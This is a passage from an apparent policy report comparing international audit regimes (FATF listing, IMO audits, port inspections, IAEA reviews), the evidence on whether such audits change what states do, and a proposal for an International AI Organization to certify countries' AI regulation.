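3. A senior politician commits the government to the plan. When the Plenary adopts the plan, FATF puts the country on its list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, which almost everybody calls the grey list.
4. The country reports its progress, usually at every second Plenary. There are three a year.
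5. When the plan is complete, a team of at least five people visits for about two days to check that the reforms are working and that the government means to keep them.
6. The Plenary removes the country if it accepts the team's findings.

FATF's *grey list* (2026) names countries that have promised to improve and describes them as "actively working with the FATF" on their deficiencies. A government that will not make this promise faces a harsher public statement.

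Monaco recently went through the whole process, starting when FATF put it on the grey list in June 2024. By mid-October 2026 the principality had substantially completed its action plan and was waiting for a decision, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). FATF removed it on 30 October, Brodie (2026) reported that day in *Monaco finally exits FATF Grey List in major victory for Principality*. Monaco's 28 months on the list show that even a small, rich country needs time to change how its authorities work.

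Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire and the Democratic Republic of the Congo left the grey list at the same time as Monaco. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) mentions no additions, so the 22 names in FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) would fall to 18. Those still listed include South Sudan and Yemen, two of the six countries that have never had an ICAO safety audit. Vietnam also stayed on the list, and FATF warned it about slow reform, according to Ghosh and Strohecker's Reuters report, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (2026).

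FATF later removes most of the countries it lists. By October 2024, it had reviewed 137 jurisdictions, publicly identified 112 and removed 85 of those after reforms, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit. This count doesn't measure how many of the 85 would have reformed without being listed. Officials from countries that have left the list often go on to help other countries, according to a chart from Uganda's Financial Intelligence Authority (2025).

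FATF can review a country solely because it joins neither FATF nor a regional body, or because it prevents publication of its evaluation. ICAO, by contrast, will not issue a public warning merely because a state has postponed its audit. FATF's rule is better for a system that depends on publicity, because it removes most of the advantage of hiding a bad report.

### What the lists ask of other governments

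FATF says its public warnings "put pressure on the identified jurisdictions to address their deficiencies". The pressure works through banks and other governments, and what FATF asks of them depends on which list a jurisdiction is on.

FATF does not ask for any extra checks on customers or payments for countries on the grey list. Regulators often go a little further. In its *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026), the Securities Commission of The Bahamas encouraged licensed firms to take the listed countries' risks into account, while noting that FATF had not called for enhanced checks. It also warned that FATF's statements about Haiti and Syria might be out of date because both countries had deferred their reports.

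The other list is officially for high-risk jurisdictions but is widely called the black list. FATF calls for enhanced due diligence for every country on it, meaning banks should look harder at who is paying whom and why. In the most serious cases, FATF's *High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions* also calls for countermeasures. A government might refuse to let the listed country's banks open branches, restrict transactions with that country, or make its own banks end their relationships with banks there. In October 2026 the list consisted of Iran and North Korea, both subject to countermeasures, and Myanmar, for which FATF asked only for enhanced due diligence.

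ICAO publishes a warning and lets each government decide what to do, whereas FATF tells governments what it wants them to do but cannot make them do it. Some governments add consequences of their own. The European Commission has its own mandate to identify high-risk third countries, and in February 2025 the EU and the United Kingdom were using both FATF lists to compile theirs, according to the Basel Institute on Governance (2025). European banks must apply enhanced checks to countries on the EU's list, so grey-listing can trigger a legal duty that FATF did not request. That duty can also outlast the grey-listing. The United Arab Emirates left the grey list in February 2024 but stayed on the EU's list until the summer of 2025, much as Thailand waited for the FAA after ICAO had cleared it.

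National authorities decide the penalties for individual banks. When TD Bank, a Canadian bank, pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024 over weak anti-money-laundering controls, it agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion. FATF had no part in the case. Grey-listing still harms careful banks in the listed country, because foreign banks may ask them more questions or stop dealing with them. FATF has therefore not solved the problem of operators being harmed by their governments' failings, and has arguably made it worse, since banks can drop a customer without giving a public reason or a hearing.

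FATF's Plenary decides by consensus, and a country's existing status stands if members cannot agree. A political split can therefore keep a country on a list or off it. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, but it has not put Russia on either of its current lists, despite repeated requests from Ukraine. ICAO's committee did not need such agreement, and it posted a warning about Russia within three months of raising its concern.

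### Audits of maritime administrations

Every merchant ship has a flag state, the country where it is registered, which is supposed to make sure the ship is safe. For years IMO had little idea how well flag states did this. States could choose to fill in a self-assessment, but IMO kept it confidential and nobody verified it, according to training slides from TRACECA, a transport programme for Europe, the Caucasus and Asia. In 2003 IMO's Assembly endorsed a voluntary audit scheme, similar to ICAO's, and left open the possibility of making it compulsory. The audits began in 2006 and became a treaty obligation in January 2016, according to IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme*.

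IMO's audits have a stronger legal basis than those in aviation. ICAO's Assembly only urges members to accept audits on schedule, but IMO's members amended eight treaties so that each party has to undergo periodic audits and correct what the auditors find. IMO still needs the state's cooperation. The state must sign a memorandum before an audit can begin, and it has a say in who sits on the team. It can also ask the IMO Council to postpone the audit in extraordinary circumstances. The first compulsory cycle reached 168 states, or 94 per cent of the membership, according to IMO. ICAO has reached 97 per cent with a weaker legal duty, although it has had much longer.

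The auditors examine states in three roles: as flag states, as port states that receive foreign ships, and as coastal states. They check whether the country has put the treaties into its own law, and how it enforces that law, inspects ships and investigates accidents. They also look at delegation, which matters more in shipping than in aviation. Many flag states leave much of their ship surveying to private companies called classification societies. The auditors examine whether the state supervises these companies, but do not audit the companies themselves. Without supervision, a state could issue certificates for thousands of ships it knows little about.

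Under the audit rules that IMO adopted in December 2025, a "finding" means that a state has broken a mandatory requirement, while a departure from a recommendation is only an "observation" (IMO, 2025). ICAO's members are still arguing over this distinction, which the United States and New Zealand wanted ICAO to draw more clearly.

On publication, IMO is more cautious than ICAO or FATF. Its rules create several levels of access:

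- Only the audited state, the audit team and IMO's Secretary-General can see the interim report and the working records.
- All member states can see the final report, the executive summary, the corrective plan and reports on progress.
- The public can see those documents only if the audited state has authorised it before the audit.
- Everyone will be able to see a chart of the state's scores in nine areas, such as legislation, enforcement and accident investigation.

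Asking for authorisation before the audit is clever, because a government has to decide on openness before it knows how bad the results are. IMO's *IMSAS Continuous Monitoring Mechanism (ICMM)* (2026) includes a specimen of the new chart, with an overall score of 58 per cent but scores of 86 per cent for accident investigation and 20 per cent for making IMO's rules known to the people who need them. The overall score is an average of the nine areas, so an area with few requirements counts as much as one with many. IMO's framework does not provide for a public warning about an immediate danger, so a passenger or cargo owner will learn less from IMO than from ICAO's results page.

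IMO reports that when its auditors followed up on the first cycle, states had resolved only a limited number of shortcomings, and some had not reported on their progress. IMO attributes this partly to shortages of money and qualified staff, and admits that it had no structured way to deal with states that did little. The IMO Council will now review each state's progress. This should embarrass some governments, but the other members have few other ways to put pressure on them.

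### A second cycle that relies more on paperwork

The next cycle runs from July 2027 to December 2036, with about 20 audits in most years. States will file information continuously, as they do for ICAO, and those that score at least 70 per cent will qualify for a shorter visit. The audit team calculates the score by averaging three percentages: completed corrections from the last audit, treaty obligations that the state appears to have put into law, and satisfactory answers to a questionnaire.

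A state that has corrected only 45 per cent of its old problems can still get the shorter visit if it scores 90 per cent on legislation and 80 per cent on the questionnaire, since its average is then 71.7 per cent. This does limited harm, because the auditors cannot skip any section with an outstanding problem and always examine the general running of the administration. But it is odd to reward a state for good paperwork when the main failure in the first cycle was that states did not carry out their plans.

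The order of the audits is harder to defend. IMO has grouped states by the date of their previous audit, and those with the most outstanding problems go first within each group. Somalia and Kiribati, which have never had an ICAO safety audit, are both due in July 2027. IMO does not consider the size of a state's fleet. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have the three largest ship registers, but their audits fall between 2031 and 2036, and Panama's is not due before July 2035. An error by one of these registers could affect thousands of ships, so IMO would do well to take size into account, as FATF does.

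### Port inspectors and unsafe ships

Shipping can rely on such a gentle audit partly because port inspections catch some substandard ships. When a foreign ship enters a port, the port state can send an inspector aboard to check its certificates and, if something looks wrong, its equipment and crew. If the ship is unsafe, the inspector can detain it until the owner has fixed the problems. Port states coordinate these inspections through regional agreements. European maritime authorities signed the first, the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, in 1982, long before IMO began auditing states.

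If a cargo ship registered in country A arrives in Rotterdam with lifeboats that will not launch, the Dutch inspector can detain it without knowing A's audit results. The owner loses money every day until the lifeboats work, while A's other ships keep trading. This is fairer than an aviation downgrade that restricts every airline in a country, and it responds to a defect that an inspector has seen.

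The members of the Paris agreement also use their inspections to rank flags. They publish white, grey and black lists based on how many of each flag's ships they have detained over three years, so shipping has a public list of bad flag states that does not depend on IMO's audits. But under the inspection regime that the Paris group introduced in 2011, a ship could count as low-risk, and so face fewer inspections, only if its flag state had undergone an IMO audit. That gave owners a reason to want their flag state audited, although members can detain a ship whether or not its flag state has been audited.

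Port inspections cannot replace the audits. An inspector has a few hours aboard one ship and can't find out whether the flag state has enough surveyors or has ever checked its classification societies. The owner of a substandard ship may also choose routes where inspections are rare. Even when inspectors find defects such as faulty lifeboats, the crew has already sailed with them.

Countries can't inspect foreign nuclear power stations the way they inspect foreign ships in their ports, because power stations don't move. A neighbouring country that worries about a station has to rely on the host country's regulator, and has few ways to press for a better one. In 2017 Lithuania barred electricity from a new Belarusian nuclear plant near its border, but Belarus still built it.

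### Nuclear reviews by invitation

Since 2006 the IAEA has offered governments an Integrated Regulatory Review Service. A government that wants a review first assesses its own system against the IAEA's safety standards. A team of IAEA staff and senior regulators from other countries then visits, usually for about two weeks. The team interviews officials, reads the rules and accompanies national inspectors to see how they work. It reviews the regulator and does not certify any reactor as safe.

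The report contains recommendations where the country falls short of a standard, suggestions for improvement, and good practices that others could copy. It does not give a score. The host can keep the report from the public, although most governments allow publication. The host also decides whether to invite the team back a few years later to see what has changed. Russia, China and the United States, all large nuclear countries, hosted reviews in 2009 or 2010.

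Since a 2014 change to EU nuclear law, member states must invite an international peer review of their nuclear regulator at least every ten years. The EU made the review compulsory without asking the IAEA to be any stricter.

States can choose whether to join the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994, but those that join must report on the safety of their civil nuclear power plants and attend review meetings at least every three years. The other parties read each state's report, send written questions and discuss the answers with its officials. Article 8 requires each party to separate its regulator effectively from any body that promotes nuclear energy. The convention has no penalty for a party that fails to do this, and relies instead on officials' discomfort at having to explain themselves to their peers.

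Amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety is difficult. After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed a binding rule on the design of new plants and the upgrading of old ones. The parties could not agree on an amendment and in 2015 instead adopted a declaration that has no legal force.

### Does privacy make regulators more candid?

The debates at the convention's review meetings are confidential, and there is a serious argument for this. A regulator that expects newspapers, opponents of nuclear power and foreign competitors to read every word will send lawyers. In private, its engineers may admit that they are short of inspectors or cannot make a powerful utility replace a pump, and colleagues who have had the same trouble can tell them what worked. Some details also have to stay secret for security reasons, as in ICAO's security audits. It also helps when a regulator invites a review,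 because people are more likely to use advice they asked for.

This argument is plausible but difficult to test, because outsiders cannot compare what officials say in private with what they would have said in public. It also has a selection problem, because a government that invites a review is probably fairly confident in its regulator, and the governments that most need outside criticism can choose not to invite one. If an invited team finds a serious problem, the host government decides how fast to act and whether to invite the team back.

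Japan's experience supports doubts about audits without enforcement. In June 2007 an IAEA team reviewed the country's nuclear regulator, which was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The team found that Japan had a comprehensive legal framework, and recommended that it clarify the roles of the regulator and a separate safety commission. Japan had also joined the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires states to separate regulation from promotion, and had gone through four review meetings by the end of 2008. The regulator was still inside the ministry in March 2011, when a tsunami disabled the cooling of the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. Japan set up an independent regulator the following year.

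Japan's case shows that two friendly reviews can leave a serious weakness in place for years, even when it is visible on an organisation chart. One country is not enough to show that publicity would have worked better. Japan's arrangement was already publicly known, so a compulsory public audit might have led to bad press but no reform.

Publishing conclusions is also more compatible with candour than the argument suggests, because officials can still speak freely in closed meetings. This is roughly what happens when a host country allows the IAEA to release its report. A sensible default would be to publish every conclusion within a fixed period and withhold only the details that could help an attacker. The audited state has even less claim to decide whether to publish when other countries have to rely on the result, as they do when they accept a foreign aircraft's certificate.

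### Safeguards are a different kind of system

The IAEA is much better known for its nuclear safeguards, which go beyond an audit of regulators. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons promise not to build them and accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. Each state keeps accounts of its uranium and plutonium, and the IAEA checks them. Its inspectors also go into the facilities to measure material, take samples, attach seals and install cameras.

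The IAEA's safety review teams check whether a country supervises its nuclear plants properly. Its safeguards inspectors check for themselves whether any material is missing from a particular plant, rather than accepting the national authority's word. The methods differ because a government usually wants the same thing as the IAEA on safety, even if it is slow or short of money, but may itself be cheating on safeguards. Calls for an "IAEA for AI" can therefore mean very different institutions, depending on which part of the agency people have in mind.

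If the IAEA's Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states, finds that a country has not complied with its safeguards obligations, the agency's statute requires the board to report the country to the UN Security Council. The Council can then impose sanctions that bind every UN member. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions on the country that December. No audit by ICAO, FATF or IMO can trigger such sanctions by itself.

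Even in nuclear safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out inspections but does not impose the main penalty, and the governments that could impose it may disagree about whether to do so. The IAEA had concluded that a building in Syria, bombed by Israel in 2007, was very likely a secret reactor. Its board reported Syria to the UN Security Council in June 2011, but the Council took no action.

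## Whether audits change what states do

ICAO, FATF and the other bodies all assume that governments regulate better when outsiders check them. For this to hold in aviation, audits have to lead states to improve, and the improvement should show in their scores. Higher scores also have to go with fewer accidents. Publishing the results burdens airlines and governments, which is justified only if states improve more than they would after a confidential report.

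Researchers study the effect of audits by comparing states before and after an audit, or listed states with unlisted ones, because no one has randomly assigned audits to national governments. Their findings depend heavily on which comparison they choose.

### Scores from one audit to the next

ICAO compared states' latest audit results with their previous ones for the ten years to 2024. In a paper for its 2025 Assembly, ICAO gave the same kind of figures for 2022 to 2024 alone.

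| | 2014 to 2024 | 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that rose | 50, by 20.76 points on average | 25, by 11.16 points on average |
| Scores that fell | 39, by 15.34 points on average | 17, by 16.98 points on average |
| Mean change | +4.94 points | about −0.2 points |

ICAO takes the ten-year result as a sign of the programme's "positive effect". It gives no mean change for the shorter period, but one can be calculated from its figures. The 25 states that improved gained 279 points in total (25 × 11.16), and the 17 that declined lost about 289 (17 × 16.98). Although most states improved, the net result was a loss of roughly 10 points across the 42 states, or an average of about 0.2 points per state.

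The means also don't show how much individual scores move. In the ten-year comparison, 26 of the 89 states gained at least 15 points and 21 lost at least 15. A regulator can decline that fast, for example if its inspectors leave for better-paid jobs at the airlines. But there are so many large changes in both directions that some of the movement probably comes from differences in measurement, such as stricter auditors or a different list of questions.

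A new edition of the list affects some states' scores more than others. The 2020 edition alone lowered the global average score by 1.53 per cent. The net change from 2022 to 2024 was several times smaller, so it is best treated as zero.

The choice of states could bias the comparison either way. ICAO sends auditors where it sees signs of trouble, so it may catch more states in decline than a random sample would. But a state that did unusually badly last time will tend to do better next time even without reforms, because some of its bad luck will not recur. The pandemic may also have weakened regulators that could not travel for inspections in 2020 and 2021.

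States also prepare for audits. ICAO held 14 workshops from 2022 to 2024, partly to help officials get ready for an audit, and 490 people from 150 states and a number of international organisations attended. Some of this preparation serves the purpose of the audits, since a regulator that writes its missing procedures in the month before a visit still has them afterwards, but some of it is just rehearsal for the visit.

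### More progress on paper than in practice

The scores for the eight critical elements suggest that preparation goes more into setting up an oversight system than into the oversight itself. Across 159 states, the global average rose from 62.47 per cent in 2014 to 68.67 per cent in 2024. The five elements that ICAO groups as "establish", such as laws, regulations and training, rose by an average of 9.6 points, while the three that cover the oversight itself rose by 3.7. The biggest gain, 14.7 points, was in the qualifications and training of technical staff, and the smallest, 2 points, was in fixing known safety problems.

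This is what one would expect if states did the easy parts of the list first. A government can pass a law or draw up a training programme before the auditors arrive, but it can't produce a three-year record of inspections in that time. Another possible explanation, more favourable to states, is that they take time to put new laws and programmes into practice, although ten years is long for such a delay.

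Results varied widely by region. In western and central Africa, the score for licensing and certification, which involve substantial work, rose sharply from 39.5 to 58.4 per cent. In both of ICAO's regions in the Americas, scores for licensing, surveillance and fixing safety problems fell.

The global average probably also overstates how well states perform. Between full audits, ICAO mostly checks whether a state has corrected earlier findings, and those checks tend to raise its score. If the state has stopped inspecting its airports in the meantime, the score usually doesn't change until the next full audit, which may be ten or more years away.

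ICAO could use its own records to learn more about whether audits change what states do. It audits states at different times, so it could compare states it visited early in a cycle with similar states it visited later, using an outcome that its auditors do not score. Delays caused by a shortage of auditors would be more useful for this comparison than delays ICAO chose because it considered a state safe.

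### The accidents that did not happen

ICAO's main evidence that the audits save lives is a chart of fatal accidents from 1975 to 2024. One line shows the actual number each year. The other shows a projected number, which ICAO calculated by multiplying each year's traffic by the lowest accident rate recorded between 1975 and 1999. The projected number rises with traffic, while the actual number has fallen.

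Using the lowest rate assumes that, without the audits, flying would never have become safer than in the best year before they began. It is still more cautious than using an average rate, which would have produced a higher projection and a larger gap. But if the accident rate had already been falling by 3 per cent a year and continued to do so, by 2024 it would be 53 per cent lower than in 1999 even without audits, and ICAO's chart would still show a large gap.

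Many other things changed in those 25 years. Airlines bought more reliable aircraft and fitted alarms that warn pilots of high ground ahead. The United States had been rating foreign regulators since 1992, and the European Union began banning airlines in 2006. ICAO accepts that the audits were one of several initiatives that reduced accidents, which is a fair reading of the chart. But in the same passage it calls the programme's transparency "instrumental" in making aviation the safest mode of transport, and a single worldwide total can't support that claim.

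A better test would compare countries and audit subjects. If the audits work, accidents should have fallen faster in states whose scores improved. And since ICAO did not audit air traffic services and airports until 2005, accidents caused by problems in those areas should have started to fall later than accidents caused by poor maintenance.

Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, tested whether ICAO members' compliance with its standards was related to their fatality rates in commercial aviation. They used negative binomial regression, a method suited to counts of rare events, and found that fatality rates were related to compliance, as well as to a country's GDP and population.

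The association with GDP makes the link between compliance and deaths harder to interpret. Rich countries can afford inspectors, but also newer aircraft, longer runways and better weather forecasts. A regression can adjust for GDP, but GDP is only a rough measure of all those things. The link also doesn't show that the audits caused the compliance.

Accidents are also too rare to be a fair measure of most individual states. At the recent world average of 2.0 accidents per million departures, a state with 100,000 departures a year would average two accidents a decade. A state twice as dangerous would average four, but it would still have an almost one in four chance of having two or fewer. Researchers can pool data from many countries and years, but the pooled result is of little help in judging whether one country's score of 75 per cent is good enough.

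### Preparedness scores and Covid-19

Covid-19 put public health audits to a harsher test, because it reached nearly every country within a few months. Since 2016, the World Health Organization (WHO) has organised voluntary Joint External Evaluations, in which foreign experts and national officials score a country's ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. Like ICAO's auditors, the evaluators examine a state's systems, such as its laboratories and disease surveillance, and hope that good systems lead to good results.

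In a 2020 paper in *Epidemiology and Infection*, Najmul Haider and colleagues tested whether countries' audit scores predicted how quickly they detected their first COVID-19 case and how many deaths per million people they had by 1 July 2020. They also tested the Global Health Security Index, a separate ranking that outside researchers compile largely from public information. Neither score was a significant predictor of deaths. Age was a much better predictor, with each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over associated with about 10 per cent more deaths.

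In a larger study published in *The Lancet* in 2022, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators examined 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. They found no meaningful association between preparedness scores and infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Infection rates were lower where people trusted their government and one another, but evaluators of laboratories would not have measured that trust.

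Defenders of the scores rightly replied that reported Covid deaths are a poor measure of how well countries did. Countries with weak surveillance miss many of their own deaths, and high scorers tend to be rich countries with old populations, which were most vulnerable to the virus. In a 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health*, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues used estimates of excess deaths and adjusted them for age. They found that countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index had fewer excess deaths after this adjustment.

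This partly restores confidence in the index, although people who had helped create it took part in the test. It is weaker evidence for the WHO's evaluations, which the study was not designed to validate. But the two scores are closely correlated (0.82 in Haider and colleagues' data), so the result is probably somewhat relevant to both.

A state with a good accident investigation agency will record more aviation incidents than a state without one, so a researcher who relied on minor incidents could conclude that better oversight makes flying more dangerous. Fatal airliner crashes are much harder to miss, which is a reason to use them even though they are rare.

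### Public listing and new laws

The best evidence that publication changes what governments do comes from efforts to stop money laundering. Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, studied whether countries adopted strong laws against financing terrorism after FATF began its current public lists in February 2010. About 20 countries had such laws in 2009, and more than 100 had them about six years later.

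Morse gave the main comparison in a book talk at the UCLA Burkle Center. After sixty months, almost all listed countries had adopted such a law, compared with only about 25 per cent of countries that FATF had not listed. Listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one, even though none of them had a strong law in 2009, when about 20 per cent of the never-listed countries did. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, were slower than some listed countries.

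The listing probably accounts for some of a difference this large. But a listed country also has an action plan with deadlines to meet, and FATF even threatened to suspend Turkey. A confidential plan with the same deadlines and threats might have achieved part of the effect, and Morse's comparison can't show how much.

It is less clear whether the laws reduced terrorism. Morse said that countries with comprehensive laws later have fewer and less deadly attacks, but that this is only a correlation. A government that passes such a law is probably already worried about terrorism and taking other steps against it. Nobody has good data on how much money laundering takes place, so researchers can't make even that comparison for it.

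### Does the grey list cost countries money?

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that FATF's lists work through banks. International banks treat a listed country as riskier and move money elsewhere. Domestic banks then find foreign business slower and more expensive, and lobby their own government to reform. In a talk, Morse gave the example of the Philippines, where cross-border lending changed little when the country first went on the grey list but dropped sharply once FATF threatened it with a worse listing.

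Economists have since reached different estimates of the loss. Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated a very large loss in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) found a smaller one in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper. Other researchers reran Morse's analysis on more countries and found no loss.

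| Analysis | Countries | Estimated effect of listing |
|---|---|---|
| Morse | 39, of which 10 listed, 2010 to 2015 | Bank inflows fall by about 15 to 16% |
| Later rerun of Morse's model | 135, of which 47 listed | Bank lending falls by 2 to 3%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Kida and Paetzold | 81, of which 28 listed, 2000 to 2017 | Capital inflows fall by 7.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | 86, of which 45 listed, mostly 2005 to 2022 | Banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP |

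The rerun is a serious problem for Morse's estimate. The original model dropped the many countries that lacked data on inflation, debt or the other control variables, which left 656 quarterly observations. Without the controls, the researchers could use 2,680. Leaving them out was reasonable because they had made little difference in the small sample. The researchers then extended the data to 2020, also tested portfolio investment, foreign direct investment and World Bank aid, and found no systematic loss in any of them.

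The researchers also interviewed people who help banks screen customers, and learned why a bank might not care much about the grey list. Banks consult dozens or hundreds of lists, and many buy commercial databases with details on people and companies. A bank that can trace who owns a particular firm in Panama has less use for a general warning about Panama. The researchers think governments reform because they believe listing is expensive, whether or not it is.

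Another weakness is that economists can get different answers by choosing different control variables, because capital flows depend on so many things, from American interest rates to the price of oil. To address this, Kida and Paetzold started with 2,842 candidate variables and used lasso, a statistical technique that discards those that add little. They ran it once to find variables that predict capital flows and once to find variables that predict grey-listing, then controlled for both sets. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss was 4.6 to 10.5 per cent of GDP.

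The estimate is hard to believe at face value. Kida and Paetzold note that only 25 per cent of emerging and developing countries had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis. Grey-listing does not require banks to do anything extra, so it would be odd if it did as much damage as that crisis. The event window covered the three quarters before and after each announcement, so other bad news from that period could have affected the result. When Kida and Paetzold narrowed the window to one quarter on each side, the loss shrank to 4.8 per cent. Only 0.7 per cent of their observations involved grey-listing.

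Lagarda and Verastegui asked a narrower question that is more relevant here. They tried to isolate the effect of the formal listing from the effect of what banks had already learned during the evaluation. Using one method, which looks for a sudden break in capital flows at the date of publication, they found that inflows fell by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Many banks update the country ratings in their compliance software only when FATF publishes its statement, which would explain a break even if the listing was expected. The losses were concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

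After a country left the list, only 40 to 70 per cent of the effect reversed. A foreign bank that has closed an account has to spend money to reopen it, and may decide that a small market doesn't justify the expense. Some of the missing money may also have moved into informal transfers or cryptocurrency, which the data do not cover. In that case the country lost less money than it seems, but the authorities could no longer see those payments.

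The smaller estimates are the most plausible. Kida and Paetzold also cite earlier research on interbank payment messages between 2004 and 2014, which found that listed countries received 7 to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, with no consistent change in the payments they sent. This suggests that foreign banks become more careful and some leave, but not that listing causes a financial crisis. If so, part of FATF's influence comes from finance ministers fearing worse effects than listing usually has.

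No comparable studies separate the effect of publishing ICAO's safety concerns from the effect of restrictions imposed by other governments. Japan and South Korea restricted Thai airlines before ICAO published its warning about Thailand, so a drop in the airlines' business that year would have had at least two causes.

### Rankings by governments and the World Bank

Public ratings also seem to influence states in fields far from banking. In *Politics by number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) studied the *Trafficking in Persons Report*, in which the United States grades other countries each year on their efforts against human trafficking. They found that countries were more likely to criminalize trafficking once the report covered them, and also if the United States put them on a watch list.

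The size of the effect is uncertain. In a separate set of estimates, countries in the lowest tier criminalised trafficking at nearly four times the rate of countries with better grades, but the margin of error ran from about 1.2 to 12 times. Appearing in the report made no clear difference in those estimates, which is in tension with Kelley and Simmons's result about inclusion. The United States can also withhold some aid from the worst-rated countries, so they face financial pressure as well as shame.

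Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, studied *Doing Business*, the World Bank's former ranking of how easy it was to run a company in each country. In an experiment, a country's rank influenced how American portfolio managers saw its investment opportunities. India's government worked for several years, across several ministries, to raise the country's rank.

Reforms that raise a country's rank in the World Bank's Doing Business index do not necessarily help its economy. The World Bank IEG's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, a review by the bank's own evaluators, drew on a database of 426 articles from 100 leading journals. It found significant associations between what the indicators measured and economic outcomes, but no proof that one caused the other. A public score that governments care about gives them a reason to reform,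 but also a reason to pressure the people who calculate it. In 2021 the World Bank ended the ranking after investigators found that staff had improperly altered the data for several countries.

### Who will sell an anonymous company?

*Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi, 2024) reports that 96 per cent of states are compliant or largely compliant with FATF's requirement to criminalise money laundering. Yet leaked documents from HSBC's Swiss bank showed bankers helping clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers showed banks and law firms around the world routinely breaking the rules.

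Leaks show that violations happen but not how common they are. To measure that, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to form a company confidentially, and e-mailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies in 182 countries. FATF's standards call for such firms to find out who their customers are, because criminals often hide money behind shell companies, which exist only on paper. The researchers sent more than 7,400 messages and varied the wording at random. Some messages mentioned FATF's rules, some offered to pay extra, and some came from customers whose profile suggested corruption or terrorism.

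Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification, and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents. Mentioning the international rules made no significant difference to firms' behaviour. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich OECD countries, and firms in poor countries sometimes did better than those in rich ones. Nershi reports a similar pattern in later field experiments with banks, where banks in wealthy countries were again among the least compliant.

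Because the e-mail exchanges stopped short of a sale, some of the firms might still have asked for a passport before registering anything, so the true failure rate could be lower. These later requests would explain the ranking only if they were much more common in rich countries than in tax havens, and there is no obvious reason why they would be.

The experiment is usually cited as proof that compliance with FATF's standards is only formal. That seems right for the OECD countries but not for the tax havens. International bodies and large governments had spent years threatening and listing the havens, and Findley, Nielson and Sharman credit FATF's blacklisting with bringing the havens' firms into line. The countries that wrote the rules had faced much less of this pressure. On this reading, public listing can change companies' behaviour as well as the law, but the organisations that draw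 up the lists have mostly used it on weaker states.

FATF could run such tests itself. Its assessors already judge effectiveness, but they rely heavily on what officials tell them and on statistics the country supplies. A few hundred e-mails from fictitious customers would cost very little, and a government could not prepare for them by passing another law.

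## The argument for certifying countries rather than AI companies

A country can regulate its own AI developers strictly and still suffer harm from a system built under weaker rules abroad. AI services cross borders over the internet, and a trained model is a set of files that a thief can copy exactly. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a remedy based on the bodies that check how states regulate aviation, shipping and banking. States would create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to examine how each country regulates AI and certify the countries that do it properly. It would not certify companies or their models. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI with the others.

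### How certification would work

The IAIO would write its standards with national regulators. It would also consult academics and AI companies, because a few companies have most of the expertise. Before certifying a country, it would check that the country's law contains the standards and that its authorities can reliably enforce them. It would probably also look at results, as FATF does.

Trager and colleagues sketch one possible set of standards, under which each country would have to license three things:

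- Frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models capable enough to endanger public safety. A licence would be necessary above a set amount of computation, for example 10^24 operations. The developer would tell the regulator in advance about the training method, data and hardware, and either the developer or a third party would evaluate the risks.
- Companies that train such models. They would have to show that their systems are secure and that they have followed the rules in the past.
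- Data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 advanced chips. They would have to account for the chips they buy, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models.

A small state without technical staff could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies, but the state would still impose any penalties. ICAO also helps weak regulators. For example, after it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, its staff and experts from four other countries gave training there.

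Trade restrictions would give the certificate its value. Suppose a company in uncertified country A trains a model. Certified country B would not let its businesses buy the model or import cars designed with it. B's chip makers could not sell advanced chips to A. Even a certified country might be unable to buy them, since governments restrict chip exports for other reasons too.

The proposal is much less clear about how a state would lose its certificate. The IAIO would certify states that "achieve and maintain full compliance", but the proposal sets no procedure or deadline for withdrawing a certificate. Full compliance is also very hard to achieve. After a quarter of a century of audits, the average state still satisfies fewer than 70 per cent of ICAO's questions. If the IAIO insisted on full compliance, it might certify almost no states, so it would need a pass mark or a short list of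 essential requirements.

### What the proposal borrows and what is new

The proposal follows aviation in having an international body audit the regulator while states with large markets enforce the results. It follows FATF in testing whether laws work, and shipping in making states write enforcement into their own law. Trager and colleagues suggest modelling the governing board on the IAEA's, which reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology.

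Certification differs from ICAO's approach more than it seems to. ICAO publishes scores and warnings and lets each government draw its own conclusions, while the IAIO would pass or fail each country, as the United States does when it rates foreign aviation regulators. The penalty would also be harsher than the American one, because an import ban would end existing trade, whereas Mexico's airlines kept their existing flights while the country was in Category 2.

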